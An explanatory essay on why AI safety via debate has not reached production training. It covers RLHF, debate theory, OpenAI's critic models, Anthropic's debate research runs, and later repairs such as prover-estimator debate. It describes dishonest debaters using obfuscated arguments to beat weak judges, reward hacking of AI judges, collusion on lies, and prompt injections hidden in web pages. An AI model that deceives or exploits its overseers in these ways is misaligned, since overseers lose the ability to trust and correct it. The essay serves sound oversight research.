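# Did missing theory keep AI safety via debate out of production training? Weighing the explanations

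## How RLHF and debate train a model

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI models. Two models argue over the answer to a question, a judge who may know far less than either of them picks a winner, and the winner gets the reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), for questions whose answers a person could not check alone. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is slightly older. People compare a model's responses, a separate model learns to predict which response they will prefer, and further training pushes the original model toward responses the separate model predicts people will prefer.

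Christiano and Amodei, who co-wrote the original debate paper, had also co-written the 2017 paper on agents playing Atari games that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats as the primary reference for RLHF. Developers later used RLHF to train ChatGPT and the leading assistants that followed it. As of October 2026, there was still no documented case of a leading developer using debate or related methods in production, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). Most of the proposed explanations for this difference depend on details of how the two procedures work.

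### RLHF

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text that comes mostly from the web. The model is not yet an assistant. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with a question about the capital of Germany, since that is also a plausible continuation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) described how OpenAI turned its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a version that follows instructions. This recipe became the standard one.

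RLHF begins with demonstrations. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who answered prompts with the kind of response they would want to see. The dataset had about 13,000 prompts, some from the contractors and some from customers. Training on these examples with ordinary next-token prediction produced a model that answers questions, though not always well.

In the next step, a contractor ranked four to nine responses from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, each with a preferred response and a rejected one. The contractor did not have to write a better answer or explain the ranking.

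These pairs are the data for the reward model, a copy of the language model whose last layer OpenAI replaced so that it outputs a single number, the score $r(x,y)$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives every item a positive strength $p$ and assumes that people prefer item $i$ to item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ and dividing through leaves a formula that depends only on the difference between the two scores:

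$$P(y_c \text{ preferred to } y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_c$ is the response the contractor chose and $y_r$ the one the contractor rejected. Fitting the reward model means making the observed choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimizing the average of this loss over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

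If the reward model scores both responses equally, it gives each a 50% chance of being chosen, and the loss is 0.69. If it puts the chosen response two points ahead, it predicts the choice with 88% confidence, and the loss drops to 0.13. If it puts that response two points behind, the loss is 2.13, so confident mistakes produce the largest corrections. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss, so the scores have no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues set one by shifting the scores until the human demonstrations averaged zero.

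The reward model learns from noisy judgments, as the contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. When Ouyang and colleagues left one group of contractors at a time out of the training data, the reward models predicted that group's preferences with 69.6% accuracy, nearly the rate at which contractors agreed with each other.

Then reinforcement learning begins: training by trial and reward, with no model answer to copy. The language model receives a prompt from a further set of 31,000, writes a response and gets the reward model's score for it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. No person takes part at this stage. Leaving aside an optional term that preserves skills from pretraining, the quantity to maximize is the average of

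$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gave it before reinforcement learning began. The subtracted term is a penalty for drift. A response that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start loses $\beta \log 10$, or about $2.3\beta$, from its score. Averaged over responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

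The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want. Most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT involved responses from the model trained on demonstrations, and a reward model has little basis for scoring responses that look different from those in its training data. As Lambert describes, if the model is optimized too strongly for reward, the reward keeps rising while the actual quality of its responses peaks and then declines. A larger $\beta$ strengthens the penalty and keeps the model closer to its starting point. Developers can also collect new comparisons of the improved model's responses, use them to train a new reward model, and repeat the process.

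### Debate

Irving and colleagues describe debate as a game. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

Many later versions give the debaters fixed roles. The proposer answers the question. The critic, which is rewarded for showing that the answer is wrong, attacks what it considers the weakest point. The proposer rebuts, the critic may reply, and the judge accepts or rejects the answer. Some versions shorten this exchange. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees the problem, the proposed answer and the critic's stance or argument, and its verdict serves as the label for the answer.

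The two debaters' rewards sum to a constant. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the proposer's expected reward is the probability that the judge accepts the answer, and the critic's is one minus that probability. If the judge would accept the answer seven times in ten, the proposer expects 0.7 and the critic 0.3. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but thought this would make things worse, because nobody has an independent test of honesty to base the reward on, and the debaters could then collude on a consistent pair of lies.

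As in RLHF, the verdict then becomes a reward, and reinforcement learning makes winning statements more likely. The same network can play both sides, as programs did when they learned Go by playing against themselves. Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. RLHF relies on the same method. Unlike an RLHF judge, who sees only finished responses, a debate judge sees an answer together with the best attack that a strong opponent could find.

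After training, the model can answer questions without a debate. The hope is that training against a capable critic has taught it to give answers that would withstand such a critic's objections. Developers can also have finished models debate each other at the time of use to improve a particular answer, but that is a different technique, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) also separates the two.

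Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." One of their examples, counting prime numbers, shows why that could be true even when the judge could never check the whole answer. Suppose the question is how many primes there are from 0 to 15, and the judge will only add and test one number for primality. The right answer is six, but the proposer says seven. The proposer must split any disputed range in half and give a count for each half. The two counts must add up to the disputed total, so if the total is false, at least one count is false too, and the critic points to it.

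| Range in dispute | Proposer's counts for the two halves | True counts | Critic disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The proposer is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge notices that 15 is 3 times 5, so the critic wins. If the proposer had said six and split honestly, every count would have been true and the critic would have had no false count to challenge. The procedure also scales well, since a range of about a billion numbers takes 30 splits and the judge still tests a single number at the end.

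The judge examined little of the question. Nobody checked the lower half of the range, which the judge accepted as sound because a critic who wanted to win chose to attack elsewhere. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that came with the paper, expressed the hope that arguments in ordinary language would also narrow, through simpler and simpler factual disputes, to a claim simple enough to judge directly.

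### The complexity result

Irving and colleagues made the intuition precise by replacing the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Computer scientists treat this as a rough standard for what is feasible to compute. They then asked which questions such a judge can settle with different kinds of help.

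With no help, the judge can settle questions in the class P, those a polynomial-time algorithm can answer. If a powerful model proposes a solution and the judge only has to check it, the judge can also settle questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions may be hard to find but are quick to verify, like a completed sudoku. The paper likens this setup, called direct judging, to reinforcement learning with a single model. When a critic is added, the judge decides whether there is an answer that no critique defeats. Each further turn adds another layer, so the judge comes to decide whether there is an answer such that for every critique there is a rebuttal that withstands every reply, and so on.

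If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the problems debate can solve are those in PSPACE, which a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include counting primes and playing perfect Go with a limit on the number of moves. By the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in the debate gives the right answer. PSPACE contains NP, and complexity theorists widely believe it is much larger.

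The short proof uses a textbook theorem that any question in PSPACE can be written as a statement with alternating "there is" and "for every" clauses, ending in a quick check. The proposer chooses the values for the "there is" clauses and the critic chooses those for the "for every" clauses, so the proposer has a winning strategy exactly when the statement is true.

The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. Both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, so in the prime example the critic always knows which half contains the false count. A critic that cannot tell has to guess, and a false answer may get through. This is the root of the later problem of obfuscated arguments, where neither debater can locate the flaw. The judge has limited time but never makes an error. The theorem also allows the judge to be chosen to suit the problem, which isn't possible with human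 judges, who may simply keep their existing beliefs.

The theorem also doesn't show that training will reach optimal play. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that self-play had worked in practice for Go and other games but had no theoretical performance guarantees. Irving and colleagues called the complexity arguments "analogies only". They claimed just that, in principle, what debate can teach could be limited by the models and the training rather than by the supervisor's inability to check an answer alone.

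### What each method asks of its supervisor

The same paper orders tasks by how well a person can perform or judge them. A person can demonstrate some tasks. There are others, such as a simulated robot's backflip, that a person cannot perform but can recognize when done well. Other tasks are harder to judge because even a finished and explained answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to see.

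RLHF needs a supervisor who can recognize good work unaided. Demonstrations help the model get started, but the reward comes from the supervisor's judgment of which finished response is better. If both responses look fine but one contains an error the supervisor misses, the reward model learns to favor whichever looked better.

In debate, the judge must recognize a flaw once the critic points it out, but doesn't have to find it. The judge must also accept that one exposed flaw can defeat a case even when the debater's other points were moving, a rule that Irving and colleagues suspected people would find unintuitive. They expected readers to be uneasy with their example of a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, which the judge settles by checking a single inference between terms the judge has never seen. Debate also depends on the critic's strength, since a proposer much stronger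 than its critic could tell lies that the critic cannot refute.

Debate is one of a family of methods called scalable oversight. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the problem as providing accurate supervision for training when tasks are too complex for people to understand and verify directly. The term's meaning has shifted somewhat. *Comprehension Audits* compares two older definitions. Amodei and colleagues in 2016 were concerned with making good use of limited human oversight, and Bowman and colleagues in 2022 with systems that might outperform people at most of the relevant skills. The first problem is a shortage of human time and the second a shortage of human ability. They call for different remedies, and debate mainly addresses the second.

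AI feedback (RLAIF) is RLHF with an AI model supplying the judgments instead of a person. In Constitutional AI, the version Anthropic introduced, a model picks which of two responses better fits a written principle. Using an AI judge doesn't determine what the judge sees, so AI feedback can be combined with debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* combines them, using a weaker model with frozen parameters to judge the debates.

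Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program instead of a judge. The program compares a mathematical answer with the known one, or runs code against tests, and typically gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. This works only on tasks for which someone can write such a check.

All of these methods are open to reward hacking, which *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines as getting high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of accomplishing the task. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes exploiting a learned reward, the danger in RLHF, from exploiting the visible cases in a test suite, the danger when a program does the checking. In debate, a model can exploit the judge. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* reports that researchers at Anthropic found signs of AI judges being swayed by longer arguments even when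 those were less persuasive. Debate could counter such tricks because the opponent gains by exposing them, but this works only if the judge takes the opponent's objection into account.

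## What developers adopted, what they left out, and five possible reasons

Leading developers have worked on debate. OpenAI published the original proposal and later built AI critics for its human raters, and Anthropic rewarded models for winning debates in research runs. But there is no public evidence that any developer uses debate as a source of reward in production training, the training that produces the models it releases or relies on internally. An explanation for this apparent gap must also be consistent with the work developers did do. If debate were unworkable, for example, Anthropic's research runs would be hard to explain.

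A method such as debate can be used at four levels. The lowest is published research, such as a proposal, a proof or a test of whether reading debates helps a judge. At the second level, a model points out possible flaws to human raters, who still decide which response is better. At the third, the method supplies the reward in a research run, but the resulting model is used only to answer a scientific question. At the highest, the method supplies the reward in production training, where a flawed method can damage the product the company sells.

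The boundary between a rater tool and a production reward is blurry, which matters most for OpenAI. If raters consult a critic while comparing responses for a production reward model, the critic influences the reward through their comparisons.

### OpenAI: critics for raters

Four years after the debate proposal, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models at OpenAI to point out flaws in summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). They named debate as one of several earlier proposals for using AI to help people evaluate AI, but their own method involved no contest. Labelers wrote critiques of summaries, and the models learned to imitate those critiques through ordinary supervised training. The researchers trained the same model to write and critique summaries so that it would have the same knowledge in both roles.

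Labelers who could see the model's critiques came up with about 50% more critiques than labelers working alone. In summaries that other people had made misleading on purpose, labelers with this help also found the intended flaw 50% more often. But the models could sometimes detect that an answer was flawed without being able to name the flaw, and Saunders and colleagues found no clear trend of larger models closing that gap. Imitation may be part of the reason, since training a critic to copy human critiques gives it little incentive to name flaws those humans would have missed. Debate does give it that incentive, because a critic gets no reward for a flaw it doesn't name.

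Two years later another OpenAI team replaced imitation with reinforcement learning. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, built CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code written by ChatGPT. For most of the training data, a contractor inserted a subtle bug into ChatGPT's code and described the bug as if in a code review. The contractor then ranked four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from the contractor's own description. The rest of the training was standard RLHF, applied to a critic instead of an assistant.

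The planted bugs made critiques easier to judge, because a contractor who knows where the bug is can see whether a critique found it. On unaltered code, where nobody had that knowledge, contractors agreed less about which critique was better, and critics trained only on such code did much worse.

CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers, but it also reported more bugs that didn't exist. The reviewers came from the pool of contractors OpenAI used for ChatGPT, had a median of five years' Python experience, and typically took about 50 minutes per review. People working with CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than people alone and invented fewer bugs than the model alone.

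McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on mostly non-code ChatGPT training data that a first rater had marked as flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When second raters reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they substantially lowered the rating for only 6%. Some of the difference comes from the critic selecting which answers to send back, though that is part of what a critic is for.

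By mid-2024 OpenAI had a critic that could find errors in the labels it used to train ChatGPT. In *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which announced CriticGPT, OpenAI wrote that it was "beginning the work to integrate" such models into its RLHF labeling. This is evidence that OpenAI had started the work and intended to continue, but it doesn't establish that the raters behind any released model went on to work with a critic, or for how long.

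No one showed that using a critic would make the final models better, either. McAleese and colleagues recognized that the ideal experiment would be to train one model on labels made with the critic's help and another on labels made without it, then compare the code the two models write. They considered this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model. They also doubted this assumption somewhat, because a critic may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones, and consistent errors in labels can do more harm in RLHF.

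OpenAI's researchers knew the debate literature. They cited Anthropic's experiments as evidence that debate was viable for reinforcement learning with several agents, and they conceded that a single critique might be substantially weaker than a debate. But they objected that earlier tests had mostly used multiple-choice questions about short science fiction stories the judges had not read. They called this a toy setting and wanted evidence from realistic work. Instead of debate, they applied the simpler method of single critiques to real data.

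OpenAI now trains production models against an adversary, but the purpose is to make them resist malicious instructions. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes adversarial training with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that tries to get such instructions past the model, for instance by hiding them in a web page the model reads. As in debate, the model improves by facing an opponent that looks for its weak points. But GPT-Red doesn't argue that an answer is wrong, and no judge has to weigh its case against a defense. An attack succeeds if the model obeys the malicious instruction, which is much easier to check than whether a long argument is sound. This shows that production training can include an adversary, at least where success is easy to define.

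### Anthropic: a contest in research runs

Anthropic went further than OpenAI in one respect, by training models on the outcome of a contest. The main account is *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023). Earlier attempts at the company had struggled because the models failed to engage with their opponents and weren't coherent enough to argue over several rounds. The 2023 project therefore replaced the rounds with a single opening statement from each debater, who argued for an assigned answer without seeing the other's statement.

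Two copies of a model based on Claude 2 debated reading comprehension questions, each with two possible answers. The debaters could read the long passage that the questions were about, but the judge, another model, could not. Debaters could quote the passage. A program checked each quotation against the text, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotations.

The judge gave each answer a logit, the raw score that a model converts into a probability. If $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the logits for the two answers, the debaters' rewards were

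$$R_A = \ell_A - \ell_B, \qquad R_B = \ell_B - \ell_A$$

The two debaters' rewards sum to zero. If the judge put 73% on answer A and 27% on answer B, the debater for A received about 1 and the debater for B about −1. Radhakrishnan's team at first added a score from a preference model, a reward model of the kind RLHF uses, but found that the zero-sum reward alone produced similar results. In some runs the team also trained the judge to predict the correct answers to 1,586 questions, and its accuracy on 500 other questions rose from 73% to 78%.

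This was debate as a reward signal, as in the 2018 proposal, but in a limited form. Anthropic and researchers at New York University had also changed the design. Their agenda had no formal structure for breaking a claim into smaller claims, and the judge considered the whole transcript instead of a single disputed point. Anthropic's judge therefore had no shortcut like the one in the prime-counting example. The designers hoped these changes would make the process less brittle, and accepted that some questions would become extremely hard or impossible to settle.

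Radhakrishnan wanted to know whether models at the level of Claude 2 were good enough for research on methods like debate, and concluded that the protocol showed promise "in a simple and constrained setting." The proposed next steps were all research: more tasks, the lack of which looked like the biggest bottleneck, then human judges, and tests of whether debate still works when the models are scheming against their overseers. There was no plan to train a released Claude model this way. Anthropic did use AI feedback in production, in the form of Constitutional AI, so it was willing to use sources of reward other than human judgment.

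Research runs with debate rewards continued into 2026, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* is one example.

### Google DeepMind, and a guess from outside

Google DeepMind's best-documented contribution is theoretical. Geoffrey Irving, the lead author of the original proposal, moved there from OpenAI and in 2023 co-wrote *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* with two colleagues. The paper establishes that the company has published research on debate, but it gives little information about how the company trains its Gemini models.

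By August 2026, Irving had also served as chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute and co-founded Resolution, an organization for research on aligning superintelligence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he guessed that the strategy of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was some character training, "some version of scalable oversight" and a lot of monitoring. He also believed that since OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, developers had been "training against models' self-critique," and not only on tasks with checkable answers. He said he didn't know for certain because he hadn't been at a developer in that period.

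Irving is guessing as an outsider, though few outsiders are better placed to guess. In the self-critique he describes, a developer shows a model the result of a task and asks the model to judge it. This is AI feedback, but no second model gains by exposing an error, and the model that did the task has no chance to answer an objection. If Irving is right, production training uses models to help supervise models but leaves out the contest that was supposed to keep them honest. He expects this kind of supervision to break down eventually as tasks get harder to judge.

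### How much silence is worth

*Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of production use, but how much that shows depends on how likely a developer would be to disclose one. If a developer that used debate would disclose it with probability $d$, and nobody ever discloses a use that didn't happen, then

$$\text{odds of use after finding nothing} = (1-d) \times \text{odds of use before looking}$$

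Suppose that, before searching, we put the chance that a developer used debate in production training at 10%. If half of the developers who used it would disclose it, finding no disclosure lowers the chance to about 5%. If only one in ten would, the chance falls only to about 9%.

System cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, are a poor source for finding out whether developers train with debate. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra covers data and training in two short paragraphs. They describe using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, but don't mention human feedback, AI feedback or rewards from programs. OpenAI has used human feedback since InstructGPT, and reinforcement learning needs some source of reward, so the absence of debate from these paragraphs is very weak evidence that OpenAI doesn't use it.

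Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, about 50 of them on alignment. Its section on training data and process has one sentence on post-training, the stage after pretraining when methods such as RLHF are used. That sentence states the aim, an assistant whose behavior fits the values in Anthropic's constitution, but names no method. A separate passage mentions that crowd workers help improve the models through "preference selection," which suggests that Anthropic still collects human comparisons. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods for the previous generation, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, among the things Anthropic did not disclose.

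Sometimes a company's wording is consistent with debate but isn't evidence that the company used it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes part of GPT-6 Astra's better alignment to changes in "grading during reinforcement learning." The graders could be people, programs, a single model or a pair of debaters.

There are better reasons to think that the public would know if a developer used debate in production. OpenAI publicized CriticGPT and GPT-Red, and Anthropic published Constitutional AI. A company that had made debate work on a flagship model could advertise it as a safety achievement, and its researchers would want credit. But a grading method that improves models is also a trade secret. It is likely, though far from certain, that no leading developer relies on debate in production. A small or experimental use in one part of the training process would be much harder to rule out.

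The lack of disclosure can also hide failed attempts, which is a worse problem for anyone choosing between explanations. A developer that ran large private trials of debate and gave up would leave the same public record as one that never tried. Anthropic's 2023 account is unusual in reporting difficulties at all, and it mentions the earlier failed attempts only in passing.

### Whether a critic without a contest counts as debate

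If CriticGPT or self-critique counts as debate, developers have partly adopted debate, and there is less to explain. CriticGPT, self-critique and debate differ mainly in where the rewards come from.

| Arrangement | Source of the critic's reward | Source of the answering model's reward | Highest grade of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's debaters, 2023 | The judge's preference for its side | The same preference with the sign reversed | Reward in research runs |
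| OpenAI's summary critics, 2022 | None, since it imitated human critiques | None, since it imitated human summaries | Experiments with raters |
| CriticGPT, 2024 | Human ratings of its critiques | Human comparisons made with its help, if OpenAI completed the plan | Tool for raters, with integration under way |
| Self-critique, as Irving described it | No separate critic | A model's judgment of the finished work | Production training, if his guess is right |

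Debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it has both an exchange of arguments and opposed rewards. CriticGPT lacked the opposed rewards, since it read and attacked an answer but was not rewarded for defeating it. Anthropic's debaters gained only at each other's expense, but they never read each other's arguments.

If OpenAI did put critics in front of its raters, ChatGPT would learn to avoid the errors that the critic exposes, which is much of what debate is for. Debate differs in what keeps the critic accurate. CriticGPT learned from contractors who knew the right objection because they had planted the bug themselves. That works as long as contractors understand the code well enough to break it in a subtle way. On a task beyond any contractor, nobody can plant the bug, and raters must decide unaided whether an obscure objection is sound. In a debate, the opposed rewards give the proposer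 a reason to expose a false objection, and the proposer has the knowledge to do it, so the judge gets help with the critic's claims as well as with the answer. Whether judges use that help well is a separate question, but debate is meant for these harder tasks.

Debate can be defined in three ways, and what needs explaining depends on the definition. Counting any judgment by a model as debate is too broad to be useful, because it leaves out the opponent, which is the reason a weak judge could supervise a strong model. Under that definition, developers adopted debate's main idea years ago through AI feedback, so there would be no missing adoption to explain.

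If using a critic counts as debate whenever its objections affect the reward, OpenAI had begun to adopt debate by 2024. We would then need to explain why it chose a single critique without a contest. Missing theory would be a weak explanation, since CriticGPT also lacked a proof that training with it rewards correct answers. Cost or simplicity would be more plausible.

No leading developer is known to have used debate in production in the eight years since it was proposed, if debate requires models that earn their reward by winning an argument before a judge. This definition fits the original argument for debate best, because that argument fails if the opponent gains nothing by refuting a lie. Any explanation for the lack of production use should also fit the fact that OpenAI was willing to build critics and train against attackers, and that Anthropic was willing to run such a contest on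 a research model.

### Five causal claims

People have proposed several reasons for the missing step, and a developer may have had more than one. To be testable, each must identify a specific factor and imply that debate would probably have reached production if that factor had been different.

- Developers kept debate out of production training because nobody could prove that it rewards correct answers under realistic assumptions, and a convincing guarantee would have led at least one of them to use it.
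- RLHF reached production and debate did not because RLHF quickly made models that customers preferred, while debate promised no comparable improvement to a product.
- Developers passed over debate because its experimental results were too weak or too inconsistent, and a clear gain over simpler methods on realistic tasks would have been enough for them to adopt it.
- Debate stayed in research because each reward costs more in computation, engineering and judging than a reward from human comparisons, AI feedback or a program, and developers would have used it at a similar price.
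- Developers saw no need to replace human feedback because its errors had not caused visible and costly failures in their products, and such failures would have pushed them toward debate.

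## What theory debate lacks, and how that could have held it back

The 2018 theorem covers two perfect debaters and a judge who never errs. Real models have limited computing power, learn through many small parameter adjustments, and would face judges with biases. A guarantee for real debate training would therefore need three more results: that an honest debater of limited ability can beat a dishonest one, that training produces the strategies that are best in theory, and that debaters can't win by exploiting the judge's consistent mistakes. Nobody had any of these in 2018. By October 2026 theorists had made a lot of progress on the first, but much less on the other two.

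### How people found obfuscated arguments

OpenAI tested debate with people in place of models. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates over physics problems in which one person defended the right answer and another defended a wrong one, before a human judge who didn't know the answer.

The dishonest debaters kept finding ways to win, so the researchers kept changing the rules. Some debaters were evasive, so the researchers introduced a format in which each side commits to a set of claims and the debate then moves to one of them. Others made ambiguous statements and chose the meaning later, so the researchers added cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a saved copy of the debater from the moment of the statement. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so it can't adjust its meaning. Software could do this exactly, but people can only imitate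 it. The rules also rewarded overconfidence. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who puts it at 99.99% looks better than an honest opponent 98 times out of 100, so the researchers switched to a score that rewards accurate probabilities instead of wins.

Researchers found a flaw in debate that they couldn't fix. A debater defending a false answer can pick a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, but has only about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater argues for this claim, then picks another, and so on. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. In this kind of argument, called an obfuscated argument, neither debater knows which claims are false. The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest one replies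 that an opponent who really knew of a mistake would point to it.

Large numbers give a cleaner example. Fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, which may be far harder. A dishonest debater can claim that such a number has no factor below some value $X$ and none above it. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false, but anyone who could always tell which one could use that ability to find the factors. Barnes and Christiano thought that judges could learn to distrust this trick. They saw no similar pattern for judges to distrust in the physics arguments, because honest arguments were long and fragile too. In two honest arguments they mapped out, less than half of the full structure contained about 30 claims, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single claim for the honest side to win.

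Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best play in a debate might take too much computation. The experiments showed that people could create this situation frequently, in ordinary language. The theoretical results had to be weakened to account for this. With unlimited debaters, cross-examination extends debate even beyond PSPACE. With debaters limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust only answers in the class MA, roughly those with a written proof that a fast randomized procedure can check. They had hoped that debate could certify a conclusion whose full argument was far too long for anyone to write out, but now called this hope "overly optimistic."

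### A hundred steps and one flaw

Suppose a proposer defends a false answer with a 100-step argument that works only if every step is true, and exactly one step is false. Both debaters know the answer is wrong, perhaps from experience with similar problems, but neither knows which step is false. The critic has time to check only five steps and must pick them at random. The critic therefore has a 5% chance of finding the flaw, so the false answer survives 95% of such debates.

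Repeatedly splitting the argument in half, as in the prime-counting example, doesn't help, because a critic who has to guess which half to pick each time has about a 1% chance of reaching the bad step.

If the judge believed critics who say that some step must be wrong, correct arguments of 100 steps would lose too, because a critic can say this about any long argument. Whether the argument is correct or flawed, the judge sees a long argument, one debater who vouches for it, another who doubts it, and a handful of steps that turn out to be fine.

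Honesty still has a slight advantage in this example. If a correct argument always wins, it scores 1 per debate and the false one scores 0.95 on average, a difference that training could pick up with enough debates. But a judge who favors the false answer by more than five percentage points, say because most people already believe it, would reverse the incentive. The difference also shrinks as arguments get longer, to 0.0005 with 10,000 steps and five checks.

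Some long arguments can survive a single mistake. Suppose the proposer claims that most of 100 studies support a drug, and lists 67 that do. If the claim is false, at most 50 studies support the drug, so at least 17 of the 67 don't belong on the list. A critic who examines five of the 67 at random will find a bad one about 78% of the time. The proposer can't hide the error in one place, because a single bad study wouldn't change the conclusion. Two of the three later repairs rely on this difference.

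### Doubly-efficient debate (2023)

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* assumes that the reasoning behind an answer can be written out so that people could check it step by step if they had the time. In the simplest version, the debaters disagree about the outcome of a long procedure. The proposer states the intermediate result halfway through. The critic, who has also run the procedure, can see whether that result is right and therefore which half contains the error. With 100 steps, seven rounds of this narrow the disagreement to a single step, which the judge checks.

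For a procedure of $T$ steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to about $T \log T$, not much more than it takes to run the procedure once. The number of questions for the human judge doesn't grow with $T$. Under these conditions, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, the honest side wins, or wins clearly more often than not if judges answer somewhat randomly. For a long contract drafted by a model, a human rater would see only a small, fixed number of sentences.

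The critic in the 100-step example could examine only five steps. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't help that critic, because its guarantee applies when the honest debater has enough computation to go through all 100. It saves human time but not the computation needed to work through the argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of a model that writes software. The model would have to document its code so completely that every plausible objection was already answered.

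Arguments that a layperson could check may also not exist for some claims. Barnes and Christiano thought that experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write down such an argument in a reasonable time. An expert's confidence may come from having seen many similar cases. In conference slides on *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras still listed obfuscated arguments and judges' biases as future work.

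### Prover-estimator debate (2025)

The next repair changes the critic's task. The proposer, here called the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The critic, now called the estimator, only gives a probability for each subclaim and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and in the last round a human judges what is left. The prover earns more the further off the estimator was, provided the bet was in the right direction.

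In the 100-step example, the estimator can say that exactly one step is false and that each step has a 1% chance of being the one. The prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, and will almost certainly pick a true step. The estimator gave that step 99%, so the error is one percentage point and the prover earns almost nothing. Obfuscation has stopped paying. (In the theorem the prover can only split a claim into a few parts at a time, because the estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of parts. A real argument of 100 steps would take several rounds.)

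But a dishonest estimator can give the same probabilities when all 100 steps are true. The honest prover can again show an error of only one percentage point, even though the estimator has called a true conclusion false. The protocol has no way to distinguish the two cases, so it rejects both.

Stability is the condition that rules out such arguments. Suppose the chance of a wrong answer is at most $\epsilon$ for each subclaim. The argument is $\rho$-stable if the conclusion then changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. For the chain of 100 steps, a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certainly false, so $\rho$ is 100. For the drug studies, about a quarter of the 67 would have to be wrong to change the conclusion, so $\rho$ is about 4.

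The theorem has two halves. If an honest prover can answer every subclaim and find a stable way of splitting the question, its expected payoff on almost every question is at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of levels of splitting. The reward on offer grows from round to round, so an estimator who lies early loses more when the lie comes out than it gained before. The other half limits what a dishonest prover can earn. For any prover there is an estimator, with only moderately more computing power, such that

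$$\text{average payoff} \le \frac{\text{share of questions answered correctly}}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta$$

Here $\eta$ is a margin that shrinks as the estimator gets more computation. A prover that is right on 80% of questions can therefore earn at most 80% of the honest minimum, plus $\eta$. This half doesn't need stability, so if stability fails, the protocol becomes less useful because it rejects correct arguments, but it doesn't start rewarding false ones.

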